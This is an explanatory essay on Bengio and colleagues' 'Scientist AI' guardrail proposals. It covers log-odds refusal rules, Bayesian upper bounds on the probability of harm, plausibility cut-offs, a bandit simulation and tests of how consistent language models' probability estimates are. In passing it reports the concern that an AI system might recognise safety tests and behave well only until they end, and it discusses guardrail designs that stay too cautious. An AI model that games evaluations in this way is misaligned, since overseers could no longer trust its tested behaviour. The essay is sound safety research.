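If H is a yes-or-no event, the estimate doesn't distinguish between larger and smaller harms above the cut-off. Suppose one answer leads to a 3% chance that a thief takes one egg, and another, a map of every nest, leads to a 3% chance that he takes forty. If H is "the thief takes at least one egg", both answers produce the same rise of 1.12. Bengio and colleagues' example of a mental-health chatbot has the same limitation. They define H as severe mental-health harm to N initially healthy users, so if N is 100 and 99 users are severely harmed, H is still false.

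Operators could use a series of events, starting with at least one egg being stolen, then at least two, and so on. If the chance that twenty or more eggs are stolen is one in 10,000 without the map and 3% with it, the map produces a rise of 5.7 on that event but none on the theft of at least one egg. Adding up the probabilities for the whole series gives the expected number of stolen eggs. The Predictor can therefore estimate how much harm to expect, even though each of its answers concerns a yes-or-no statement.

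The formal accounts differ on when to consider the degree of harm. Richens and colleagues define harm as a quantity from the start, so a large loss counts for more than a small one. Beckers and colleagues think one must establish whether harm occurred before asking how much, and they develop a numerical account in *Quantifying Harm*. The refusal rule is closer to the second approach, since one must define the harmful event before measuring anything about it.

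### An honest answer that recommends an agent

A forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, objects that the system could be dangerous even if it works as planned. Asked "How can cancer be cured?", it would give a series of steps, one of which might be to build an AI agent to solve cancer. A user who followed that step would then have the kind of system the design was meant to avoid.

The Predictor returns only probabilities, but a researcher could still submit a series of plans and ask how likely each is to produce a cure for cancer within twenty years. The highest honest estimate might be for "Build a highly capable agent and instruct it to cure cancer."

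Whether the policy layer withholds that probability depends on H. The example H about escape from oversight would not lead it to withhold the probability, because that H covers only the actions of the deployed system, and the researcher's agent is a different system. Operators could write a broader H, such as "before 2040, any AI system operates for a month after its owners have tried to shut it down". The Predictor would then have to forecast whether the researcher builds the agent and loses control of it.

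Even with the broader H, the policy layer might not withhold the answer. Many companies already build agents, so the event may be fairly likely whatever the system says, and one more recommendation to build an agent adds little to its probability. Releasing the answer could then be reasonable. The policy layer would be more likely to withhold a new and detailed method for building such an agent, since other sources would not supply it.

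Operators could ban all answers that help anyone build an agent, but this would conflict with helping people build more capable AI safely, one of the uses Bengio and colleagues foresaw in 2025. H would have to distinguish agents that people can control from agents that they cannot, which again raises the difficulty of defining loss of oversight. The 2026 theorem does not help here either, because this Predictor has hidden nothing.

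## Estimating how much an answer adds to the chance of harm

Once the operators have written H, the policy layer can ask the Predictor how much a particular answer would raise its probability. Definition 5.9 of the 2026 paper expresses this as a difference between two log-odds:

rise = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = noprediction))

"Logit" is another word for log-odds. The first term is the log-odds of H if the user receives the answer, and the second is the log-odds of H if the user receives "noprediction". For the northern valley these were −3.48 and −4.60, so the answer raised the log-odds by 1.12.

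Q is still the Predictor, and Q̃(y | x) is the reply the user receives to a query about statement y in context x. The policy layer attaches a separate context, c, when it queries the Predictor about harm. This context can include facts that the user's query leaves out, such as the user's earlier questions. Both terms use the same c, so any difference between them comes from the answer.

The layer would release a number q. Usually q is the Predictor's answer to the query, but releasing an answer can change the thing it predicts. Suppose the chance that hikers see eagles next spring is 0.7 if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast q draws extra hikers and raises the chance to 0.7 + q/8. A published forecast of 0.7 would be too low, because the chance would rise to about 0.79. A forecast of 0.8 would be right, since 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The layer looks for a q that is still the Predictor's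 estimate after people have seen it, or the closest it can find.

### Setting a variable instead of observing it

The notation do(...) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. It marks a variable that someone sets rather than only observes.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gives an example of an imaginary test lab where technicians charged some of 500 batteries slowly and the rest quickly. Of the slowly charged batteries, 59.8% still held a good charge after 500 cycles. But most of these came from a newer production line, whose batteries last longer anyway. Under slow charging, 20.4% of the older line's batteries held up, compared with 78.1% of the newer line's. The older line made 44.2% of all the batteries, so if the technicians had charged every battery slowly, the share that held up would have been 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781, or 52.6%. This is the do() rate,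 which is lower than the observed rate of 59.8%.

The policy layer releases mostly harmless answers, so harm rarely follows a release. Someone who looked only at that record would conclude that releasing answers is safe. Estimating the effect with do() means asking what would happen if the layer released this answer to this asker, regardless of its usual reasons for releasing one.

Bengio and colleagues require that a do() term change only the Predictor's beliefs about the future. If we observe that a stranger received the location of a nest, we might infer that somebody had checked his credentials. Using a do() term to set the release gives no such evidence about his past.

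Bengio and colleagues also require training on questions of this form, and suggest generating them from small pieces of the causal models. Developers could add toy situations in which a published prediction changes the outcome, and record the results in the dataset. The mathematics is unfinished because the paper's formal language for statements doesn't cover do() queries. The paper sketches a fix but leaves it to later work.

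### Why the baseline is withholding

The layer can only release or withhold an answer, so it compares the chance of harm under each option. This excludes harm that would happen anyway. The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer amounts to doing nothing, an assumption that already caused trouble with refusals that reveal information.

Withholding an answer is sometimes more dangerous than releasing it. Suppose a nurse asks which antidote works against a poison, and H is "the patient dies within a week". With invented numbers, the chance of H is 5% if the layer releases the answer and 30% if it does not. The rise in log-odds is then −2.10, which is below any positive trigger threshold, so the layer releases the answer.

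When an answer lowers the estimated chance of harm, the reduction has no further effect. The rule applies to each answer separately, so even a thousand life-saving answers would not help a dangerous one pass. The antidote answer could also fail a second check in which H concerns deliberate poisoning, and the patient's death would not count in that check. Bengio and colleagues mention running a risk budget across many releases, which would raise the question of whether life-saving answers should offset dangerous ones, but they leave such budgets to future work.

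### Two routes to the number

The Predictor can produce each harm estimate in a single pass or by averaging over the Explainer's hidden statements. For the northern valley, these statements might concern the asker's intent, his skill and his other sources of information. The invented numbers in the table below reproduce the 1% and 3% from the valley example. The 50% is the assumed share of collectors skilled enough to climb to a nest.

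| Who is asking | Probability | Chance of theft if withheld | Chance of theft if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a collector | 95% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| A collector who can find the nest without the system | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| A collector who cannot | 4% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The probabilities in the second column apply to both outcomes because do() does not change the past, including who the asker is. The whole rise comes from the third row. A warden who thinks that collectors of this kind make up 0.4% of askers, not 4%, can say so, and the operators can look into it. If she had only a direct estimate of 3%, she would have no specific assumption to dispute.

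### One asker in a million

Large-scale harms involve much smaller probabilities. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in a million people who ask a certain technical question intends mass harm. Such a person succeeds one time in 1,000 with the answer and one time in 5,000 with other sources alone. Nobody else who asks does any harm.

- If the layer releases the answer, the chance of harm is 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or 10 in 10 billion.
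- If the layer withholds it, the chance is 1/1,000,000 × 1/5,000, or 2 in 10 billion.
- Releasing the answer therefore adds 8 in 10 billion.

Answering one person adds only a tiny chance of harm, but if a billion people asked, the answers would cause 0.8 extra events on average, before accounting for how many people each event would kill.

The rule measures the rise in log-odds, though, and the answer multiplies this asker's odds of causing harm by five. If H counts only harm by this asker, the rise is ln 5, or 1.61, which is more than in the egg-theft case. If H counts harm by anyone, the baseline includes the risk from everyone else. If the chance that somebody causes such harm this year is already 1 in 10,000, the rise is 0.000008. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

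| Inputs | Rise in probability | Rise in log-odds if H counts only this asker | Rise in log-odds if H counts anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 in 10 billion | 1.61 | 0.000008 |
| One asker in 10,000 intends harm | 800 in 10 billion | 1.61 | 0.0008 |
| Success with the answer is 1 in 100 | 98 in 10 billion | 3.91 | 0.0001 |
| Success without the answer is 1 in 1,100 | 0.9 in 10 billion | 0.10 | 0.0000009 |

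With the narrow H, the share of askers who intend harm drops out because it multiplies both estimates, so only the two success rates matter, and in practice only their ratio. With the broad H, the share matters as much as the success rates, but all of them are tiny next to a background risk unrelated to the asker, so the layer would release every answer in the table. An operator could choose a definition in between, such as harm by the asker or by anyone he passes the answer to.

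Both estimates lie below the one-in-a-million floor on probabilities from the earlier example, so the layer would treat them as equal and calculate a rise of zero. To catch this harm, an operator needs a floor below 2 in 10 billion and estimates that are reliable at that scale.

Of the three inputs, the share of askers with bad intent is probably the hardest to know, and uncertainty about it raises the estimate. Suppose the Predictor assigns 99% probability to a share of one in a million and 1% to a share of one in 1,000. The average share is about 11 in a million, so the estimated rise in the probability of harm is about 11 times what it would be if the share were known to be one in a million. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the 1% case. The 2024 harm bound is even more cautious because it uses the worst theory that remains plausible instead of an average.

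The average is also hard to compute. If the Predictor estimates it by sampling 1,000 hypothetical askers at random, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of them intends harm, so the estimate would nearly always be zero.

Statisticians solve this with importance sampling, which means drawing rare cases far more often than they occur and then counting each one for less. For instance, half of the imagined askers could be malicious, with each malicious asker counting for two millionths of a person. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply the method to harmful outputs from language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample responses from an unsafe model and reweight them to match the model under study, and can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. This method would help the policy layer calculate what the Predictor's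 beliefs imply, but would not correct errors in those beliefs.

### Do the probabilities of current models fit together?

Averaging over hidden factors works only if the probabilities are consistent. By the law of total probability, the chance of an event equals its average chance across the hidden states, weighted by how likely each state is. If the Predictor directly estimates the chance of egg theft at 1%, but the weighted average from its table of askers is 4%, at least one number is wrong. Training a Scientist AI would penalise such mismatches. Potash tested whether seven current models avoid them without that training.

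In one test item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and a table gives each source's past accuracy. Potash asked the model for the probability of closure, the probability that one particular source is careful, and the probability of closure in each of two cases, if that source is careful and if it is careless. Each question went to the model in a separate conversation, without its earlier answers. The correct figures are a 25.8% chance that the source is careful, an 11.4% chance of closure if it is, and a 37.4% chance of closure if it is not. Weighting the two closure figures by the probability of each case gives 30.7%, the correct answer to the direct question.

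Other items concerned faults in a pump, or claims built from several linked facts. Some items stated every probability, while others used words such as "usually". Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table gives the results in log-odds. The average gap is the distance between a model's direct answer and the average of its own parts. Potash also asked some items in three wordings to estimate how much of the gap persists across them. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap.

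| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error of the direct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
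| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The two best models had average gaps of less than two percentage points. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, but the sample was too small to tell for the other three. The most consistent models reasoned least, and when a reworded question made a model reason longer, its answers became neither more nor less consistent.

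The errors are large for a refusal rule. Gemini's average error on a single estimate, 0.73, is larger than the 0.69 threshold in the egg-theft example, though some of that error comes from turning words like "usually" into numbers. The rule subtracts one estimate from another, which cancels any error they share. Potash found that the persistent gaps mostly varied from item to item, with no shared bias that a fixed correction could remove. The "release" and "withhold" questions differ by only a few words, so their errors may be more alike than errors on unrelated items, but the study did not test such pairs.

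Averaging over hidden states was not reliably better than answering directly. Across all items, it came closer to the truth 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. When DeepSeek's averaged and direct estimates were far apart, its largest errors were in the probabilities of the hidden states, which correspond to the share of askers with bad intent.

Disagreement between the routes can still serve as a warning. Direct answers that differed from the other route's estimate by more than 0.5 had two to five times the error of those that differed by 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A policy layer could use both routes for every harm question and withhold the answer when they disagree.

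The models did well on the battery items, which tested do() questions. Each model was given ten checks, and the only notable failures were by DeepSeek and GLM, which both missed the same item. They gave the observed rate for a charging method instead of the rate that would result from setting it. DeepSeek answered 67.35% instead of the correct 60.5%. But these items came with complete tables of counts, which no policy layer will have for a stranger's intentions.

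Potash kept the true probabilities of events and hidden states between 10% and 90%, and treated any answer below 1% as 1%. When he lowered that limit to 0.1%, Gemini's average gap grew from 0.26 to 0.37, while the other models' gaps barely changed. We can therefore learn little from the study about estimates near one in a billion.

### Forecasting records

A model's probabilities can be fully consistent with one another and still be inaccurate. Researchers usually test forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

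Language models have improved quickly by this measure. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135, compared with about 0.20 for a GPT-4 model from late 2023. Two other studies put human forecasters at 0.149 and 0.121. Later that year, *AIA Forecaster* claimed that its system matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a public set of questions about world events.

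Newer models do not outperform human judgment in every domain. Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, which took place after the models' training data ended. None beat the betting market's Brier score.

Scores like these are almost useless for judging a model's estimates of rare harms. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in a billion and a model estimates it at 1 in 10,000. The estimate is 100,000 times too high, but if the event does not happen, the error adds only a hundred-millionth to the model's Brier score for that question. A test with a few hundred questions would not detect it.

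In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied extreme outcomes by asking models to forecast the full range of outcomes for quantities that grow at an accelerating rate but may suddenly change course, as can happen in epidemics and financial markets. More capable models did worse. Their highest projections followed the growth too aggressively, while their lowest projections hardly moved. Yet the more capable models looked better when the same forecasts were scored only on whether a quantity would pass a conventional cut-off.

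H is a yes-or-no event with a cut-off. If H is "more than a million people fall ill", for example, the cut-off may lie in the upper range where Merrill and colleagues found the failure. A model with this failure might overestimate the probability of H, which would tend to make the layer too strict. But the rule depends on the difference between two estimates, and an inflated baseline can hide an answer's effect.

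### Events that have never happened

We can check a forecaster's calibration by collecting all the occasions when she said 10% and counting how often the event followed. We can't do this for an event that has never happened. If each release of an answer carried the one-in-a-billion chance of harm from the example, there would be a 74% chance of getting through 300 million releases without any harm, so a clean record of that length is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

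The increase in the probability of harm is harder to check than either probability alone because, as with patients and treatments, nobody can observe the same asker both with and without the answer. A randomised trial could compare groups of askers, but it would require giving dangerous answers to people chosen at random.

Researchers face a milder version of this problem when they estimate how often a language model produces harmful text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, where generating text and counting the events would take too much computation. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. The paper also introduces scoring rules designed for very small probabilities, which would address the weakness of the Brier score. In *Quantifying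 Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), a different method for rare behaviour agreed closely with direct sampling wherever the researchers tried both, and they claimed accuracy only over that range. Researchers can sample a language model as often as their budget allows, but they can't rerun the world to count how often an answer leads to harm.

The accuracy argument for the Predictor doesn't fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the Predictor's answers come within a shrinking margin of the Bayesian posterior on nearly all the queries it receives. That margin is a difference in probability, and an error of 1 in 10,000, though excellent for most purposes, is 100,000 times larger than the risk in the example. The exceptions to "nearly all" could also include a question that only one malicious person asks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that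 the Predictor may remain overconfident on rare queries, and they recommend conservative margins.

Estimates for unprecedented events rely on the assumption that new events follow old causal mechanisms. A catastrophe may have no precedent, but people have tried and failed at similar technical tasks, and have looked for dangerous information elsewhere. Researchers can compare the Predictor's estimates for those steps with what happened. The success rate of 1 in 1,000 could be based on how often people of similar skill complete similar tasks.

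Multiplying the steps together then assumes that the few people with bad intent resemble the people in those records. If people with bad intent were ten times as likely to succeed as the people in the records, with or without the answer, the true rise would be 8 in a billion instead of 8 in 10 billion, and no past event would reveal the mistake.

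## Upper bounds on harm when the true theory is unknown

The Predictor estimates harm by averaging over the theories that might explain the data, weighted by their posterior probability. If the theories with most of the weight predict that an answer is safe but the true theory predicts harm, the estimate will be too low even if the Predictor computes it perfectly. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues measured safety against the posterior, not the truth, so their guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

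In 2024, Bengio and colleagues asked whether a system could calculate a ceiling that the true probability of harm is unlikely to exceed, without knowing which theory is true. They had in mind a guardrail that accepts or rejects an AI agent's proposed actions, but releasing an answer is also an action. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explained that he wanted such a check on every action because tests before release are spot checks, and an AI system might recognise them and behave well only until they end.

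### The committee

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which one. If the members average their estimates of harm and the right member is in the minority, the average gives her warning little weight. The cautious option is to take the highest estimate. The true probability of harm cannot be higher, because one of the members is right.

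Theories differ in how well they fit the data, and a large enough set of them will include one that predicts disaster from everything. The system therefore needs to consider how plausible each theory is, as measured by its posterior weight.

Suppose someone asks about the northern valley, and three theories could explain the district's past egg thefts. The numbers are invented.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of H if the answer is released | Weight × chance |
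|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves are locals who know the valleys already | 60% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Thieves are passing visitors | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| An organised ring collects the system's answers | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |

The average is the sum of the last column, 5.2%. If the ring exists, the true chance is 40%, nearly eight times as high. An operator who withholds answers when the chance of H exceeds 10% would release this answer.

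The simplest rule that Bengio and colleagues propose picks the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses that theory's harm probability as the ceiling. Here it picks the ring, so the ceiling is 40% and the operator withholds the answer. But if the ring has too little weight, the rule can miss it. With weights of 69%, 30% and 1%, the products are 0.69%, 0.6% and 0.4%, so the rule picks the locals and sets the ceiling at 1%, although the harm probability under the ring theory is still 40%.

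### When the data are independent

The rule becomes reliable once the true theory has more weight than any other. This eventually happens if the data are independent, which here means that every observation comes from the same distribution and earlier observations do not affect later ones. For example, a warden collects such data by checking a randomly chosen valley each week in a district where nothing changes.

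Suppose thieves have visited 30% of the valleys, and a rival theory puts the figure at 20%. Each valley checked raises the log-odds of the true theory against its rival by 0.028 on average. If the true theory starts with a tenth of its rival's weight, it takes about 82 checks on average to catch up. Against a rival that puts the figure at 29%, it takes about 9,500 checks.

Bengio and colleagues prove the general result, which they call true theory dominance. If the true theory has a prior probability above zero, the set of theories is countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and no two theories predict the same observations, then the true theory's weight tends to 100%, and from some point on it is always the largest.

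Suppose the true theory has 50% of the weight and gives H a probability of 10%, so the product of the two is 5%. If the rule selects a different theory, that theory has a product of at least 5% and a weight of at most 50%, so it gives H a probability of at least 10%. Whichever theory the rule selects, its harm probability is therefore an upper bound on the true one.

An operator can't use the theorem to determine when that point has arrived. The number of observations needed depends on how similar the rival theories are, and Bengio and colleagues give rates of convergence only under extra assumptions. By that point the average has improved as well, because with half of the weight on the true theory, it can't be less than half the true probability of harm.

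### When the data depend on earlier events

A policy layer's data will not be independent, because its releases change what thieves do next. When it withholds an answer, nobody observes what the answer would have caused. The theories of the locals and the ring could fit every record equally well until the layer releases the location of a nest. If it keeps withholding that location, the true theory may never become more probable than the other.

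For this case Bengio and colleagues rely on a weaker fact, that the true theory's weight is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. When the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its weight never rises on average. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 10%, so the inverse starts at 10. If the inverse had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 200, then tracking it and stopping when it reached 200 would give an average above 10, which is impossible. So with a probability of at least 95%, the true theory's weight never falls below 0.5%.

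In general, if the operator accepts a chance δ of failure, the true theory's weight stays above δ times its prior with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound can't be improved much. Suppose the true theory starts with a weight of 10% and gives a 5% chance of a theft in the first spring, while its only rival makes the theft certain, and the two agree about everything observed afterwards. If the theft happens, the true theory's weight drops to about 0.55% and stays there.

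Dividing the largest product in the table by the 0.5% floor gives an upper bound on the probability of harm of 4% ÷ 0.5%, or 800%. This bound is valid but useless, since no probability can exceed 100%.

### The plausibility cut-off

A better bound uses the floor to limit which theories the system considers. The system ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a set fraction, called the plausibility cut-off, of the combined weight of that theory and all the heavier ones. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps.

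In the example, no theory is more probable than the locals' theory, so its fraction is 1. The visitors' theory has 30% out of a combined 90%, or 0.33, and the ring has 10% out of 100%, or 0.10.

| Plausibility cut-off | Theories kept | Ceiling on the chance of H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | locals | 1% |
| 0.2 | locals, visitors | 2% |
| 0.05 | locals, visitors, ring | 40% |

With a high cut-off, the "ceiling" can be lower than the average of 5.2%. A cut-off is only safe if it is small enough to keep the true theory, and Bengio and colleagues prove that any value below δ times the true theory's prior is small enough. The floor keeps the true theory's weight above such a cut-off, and the combined weight of all theories never exceeds 100%, so the true theory always passes.

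This guarantee covers all questions over the whole run with a single 5% chance of failure. If each answer carried its own 5% chance, a million answers would produce about 50,000 failures. An asker gains nothing by hunting for a question that slips through, as long as the true theory stays among those kept. If the true theory does drop out, many answers could go wrong together.

To choose the cut-off, though, the operator must know the prior weight of a theory that nobody can identify.

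### From the chance of harm to its rise

The refusal rule compares the chance of H with and without the answer, while the 2024 bound limits the chance of H itself. Subtracting the bound without the answer from the bound with it does not limit how much the answer raises the chance of H. Suppose that under the ring theory, the chance of H is 1% if the layer withholds the answer and 40% if it releases it, while under another plausible theory a theft may happen anyway and the chance is 40% in both cases. Both bounds are then 40% and their difference is zero, even though the answer raises the chance of H by 39 percentage points under the ring theory.

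The layer could instead calculate the rise in log-odds under each plausible theory and take the largest. The ring theory gives a rise of 4.19, far above a trigger threshold of 0.69. The proof still applies if the true theory is among the plausible ones, because the rise under it can't exceed the largest. Bengio and colleagues do not take this step, and the 2026 design applies its threshold to the Predictor's average.

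### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulation small enough to do the Bayesian calculations exactly. An agent repeatedly chooses among 10 slot-machine arms. Each arm has 10 features that are on or off, and a hidden list specifies which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has turned on, and random noise makes each reward vary. The agent starts with equal belief in all 1,024 possible lists, learns from each reward, and prefers arms it expects to give high rewards.

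If a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, which counts as a death. High rewards are therefore dangerous, a design meant to mimic businesses in which profit conflicts with safety. Each episode lasts at most 25 turns. Before each turn, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeds a rejection threshold. If it removes all of them, the episode also ends.

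They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails.

| Estimate that the guardrail uses | Result |
|---|---|
| The true chance of explosion, which a real system could not know | Almost no deaths at low rejection thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| The average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds; at higher ones, frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true chance |
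| The theory with the largest weight × chance | Very cautious, with few deaths and little reward |
| The highest chance among theories that pass the plausibility cut-off | Depends strongly on the cut-off |

The agent often died at a 10% threshold even when its guardrail used the true probability of death, because the risk accumulates over repeated actions. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of death, dies 93% of the time.

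With a cut-off near 1, the last guardrail rarely rejected anything. The agent earned more but died often, until it died so early that its reward fell too. With a cut-off near 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every arm, even at high thresholds, so the agent survived but earned little. Intermediate cut-offs performed much like the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer them.

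The safe settings were also close to the useless ones. Each list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs a cut-off below about 1 in 20,000. A cut-off of 0.01 is too high for this. Before the first payment all lists have the same weight, so the rule keeps only 100 of them, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break, and the true list is probably not among them.

In a separate run of 10,000 episodes, the agent chose arms at random, and the simulation ignored rejections and explosions. Bengio and colleagues counted how often the upper bound was at or above the true chance of explosion. With larger cut-offs, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true 50% chance of explosion, the bound was usually too low when the cut-off was large. The high overall success rate came from the less dangerous arms. A guardrail exists to catch the dangerous ones, so that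 rate is weak evidence that it works.

### If the true theory is not on the list

In the simulation, the true list was always one of the 1,024. In other settings, the true theory might not be among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, that heads comes up 70% of the time or 30% of the time. After 100 flips, 55 heads and 45 tails would be an ordinary result, and it would make the system favour the 70% theory by almost 4,800 to 1. As the flips continue, the favoured theory will keep switching forever. If the two theories give different probabilities of harm, the upper bound on harm will change with each switch.

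They note that in the independent case, the weight still settles on the theories closest to the truth. But closeness here means predicting the observations well, and a theory can predict the warden's records almost perfectly while being badly wrong about what a ring of thieves would do with a map.

The proofs also need the set of theories to be countable, for a similar reason. If a theory can put the rate of theft at any number between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many theories, and a smooth prior gives each one a probability of zero. The proofs then don't apply, although related results exist for some well-behaved families. Rounding the rate to six decimal places formally solves this, but it spreads the prior over about a million theories.

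An online critique, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the bound shifts the difficulty to verifying that the system's set of theories contains one that models the world correctly wherever harm is at stake. Anyone who could verify that would already have most of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The critique also objects that no weaker guarantee remains if the assumption fails. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text produced with language models, so the critique has no authority beyond its argument.

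The argument is partly right. A system can include the true theory without anyone being able to recognise it, just as a list of all possible computer programs includes the correct one, if the world works like a program. A Scientist AI's prior covers programs in this way, but the true theory's prior probability would be tiny. If a prior picks a program's code by flipping a coin for each bit, a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, gets a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. The cut-off would have to be smaller still, and a model of the world that included egg thieves would be much longer than that. With so many theories included, some would predict harm from almost any answer. The difficulty is therefore how many useful answers the system must withhold to keep the true theory included.

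The theorem describes the worst case. Informative data would usually raise the true theory's probability well above its floor, and a higher cut-off would then keep the theory, but nobody could confirm that this had happened.

### Problems the authors leave open

When Bengio and colleagues introduced the paper on the same forum, a co-author called it "basically maths plus some toy experiments". The paper assumes an oracle that supplies exact posteriors and harm probabilities, and the co-author agreed that building the oracle is probably the hard part. Building it may require extracting a model's knowledge, including things people can't check. The co-author described the goal as a safety case that involves proofs, which is less than a formal proof of safety.

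Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. They concern excessive caution, estimating the posterior, finding the cautious theory fast enough, working with partial theories, turning harm described in ordinary language into a variable, and errors in the learned estimates.

Three of the six are about computation. The paper proposes estimating the posterior with a trained neural network, as in the 2026 design. But the network would also have to find the theories that pass the cut-off, which the paper calls much harder than estimating the posterior. A complete theory of the world is too large to examine for every question, so the paper suggests using partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. The Explainer's hidden statements resemble such stories, although the 2026 design averages over them instead of searching for the worst.

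A substitute that needs less computation would be to train ten networks separately and use the highest of their harm estimates. Even if each network behaved like a random draw from the posterior, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the ten represented a given theory with 1% of the posterior weight.

The system may remain too cautious however much data it collects. "Any answer that nobody has released before causes harm" is a simple theory, and a record of harmless releases does not contradict it, because all of those answers are now old. As long as the theory passes the cut-off, the system cannot release a new answer. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a version in which an agent hands control to a mentor to learn and to stay safe, and proves that the share of time under the mentor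 shrinks toward zero. Its safety theorem still depends on the prior weight of the true environment.

Errors in the network's estimates can make the upper bound too low or too high. It is too low if the network overlooks the most alarming plausible theory. It can be too high because taking a maximum tends to select overestimates. Suppose 100 theories should all give the same rise in log-odds, and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.4, close to that of the best model in Potash's test on single estimates. The highest of the 100 estimates would typically be about 1.0 too high, enough to withhold a harmless answer at a threshold of 0.69. Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct conservatively for such errors, but they don't yet have a method.

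## Setting the threshold for withholding an answer

The refusal rule withholds an answer once the rise in the log-odds of H reaches the trigger threshold, α. Bengio and colleagues want operators to choose α conservatively to allow for errors in the estimates, but they don't suggest a value.

The layer withholds an answer that would multiply the odds of harm by e^α or more, where α is the threshold. With α at 0.69, as in the egg-theft example, an answer may almost double the odds. With α at 0.1, it may raise them by about 10%. With α at 0, the layer would withhold even an answer that has no effect on H, because such an answer multiplies the odds by 1, which equals e^0.

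### What a doubling permits

The same multiple allows very different amounts of added risk, depending on how likely H is if the layer withholds the answer.

| Chance of H if withheld | Chance of H at which α = 0.69 stops the answer | Added chance at that point | α needed to stop an answer that adds one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
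| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 percentage points | 0.0001 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 percentage points | 0.000004 |

Suppose H is an epidemic that kills a million people somewhere in the world within ten years, and its probability is 1% if the layer withholds the answer. An answer that adds one in a million to that probability causes one death on average. The layer releases it because it raises the log-odds by only 0.0001. The layer would also release an answer that added 0.9 percentage points, which would cause 9,000 deaths on average.

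A limit on the multiple does make sense as a limit on responsibility. If an answer doubles the chance of a rare harm, half of the resulting chance comes from the answer. But a regulator who wants to prevent deaths would care more about the added chance and the number of people it threatens.

Operators could apply both tests and withhold an answer if it doubles the odds of H or adds more than one in a million to the probability of H. The second test uses the same two estimates, though Bengio and colleagues don't include it. It would be hard to apply in the epidemic case, because the Predictor would have to distinguish 1.0000% from 1.0001%.

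### The floor under small probabilities

Bengio and colleagues set a floor, ε, for small probabilities. This floor also determines which rare harms can trigger the rule, but they do not specify its value.

For example, the floor might be 1 in a million, and the chance of harm might be 1 in 100 million if the layer withholds the answer.

| Chance of H if released | True multiple | Rise without the floor | Rise with the floor | Decision at α = 0.69 |
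|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 million | 90 | 4.50 | 0 | release |
| 1.9 in a million | 190 | 5.25 | 0.64 | release |
| 2.1 in a million | 210 | 5.35 | 0.74 | withhold |

The first answer makes the harm 90 times as likely, but the layer calculates no rise. If a million people received answers like it, each creating a separate risk of this size, the answers would cause 0.9 harmful events on average.

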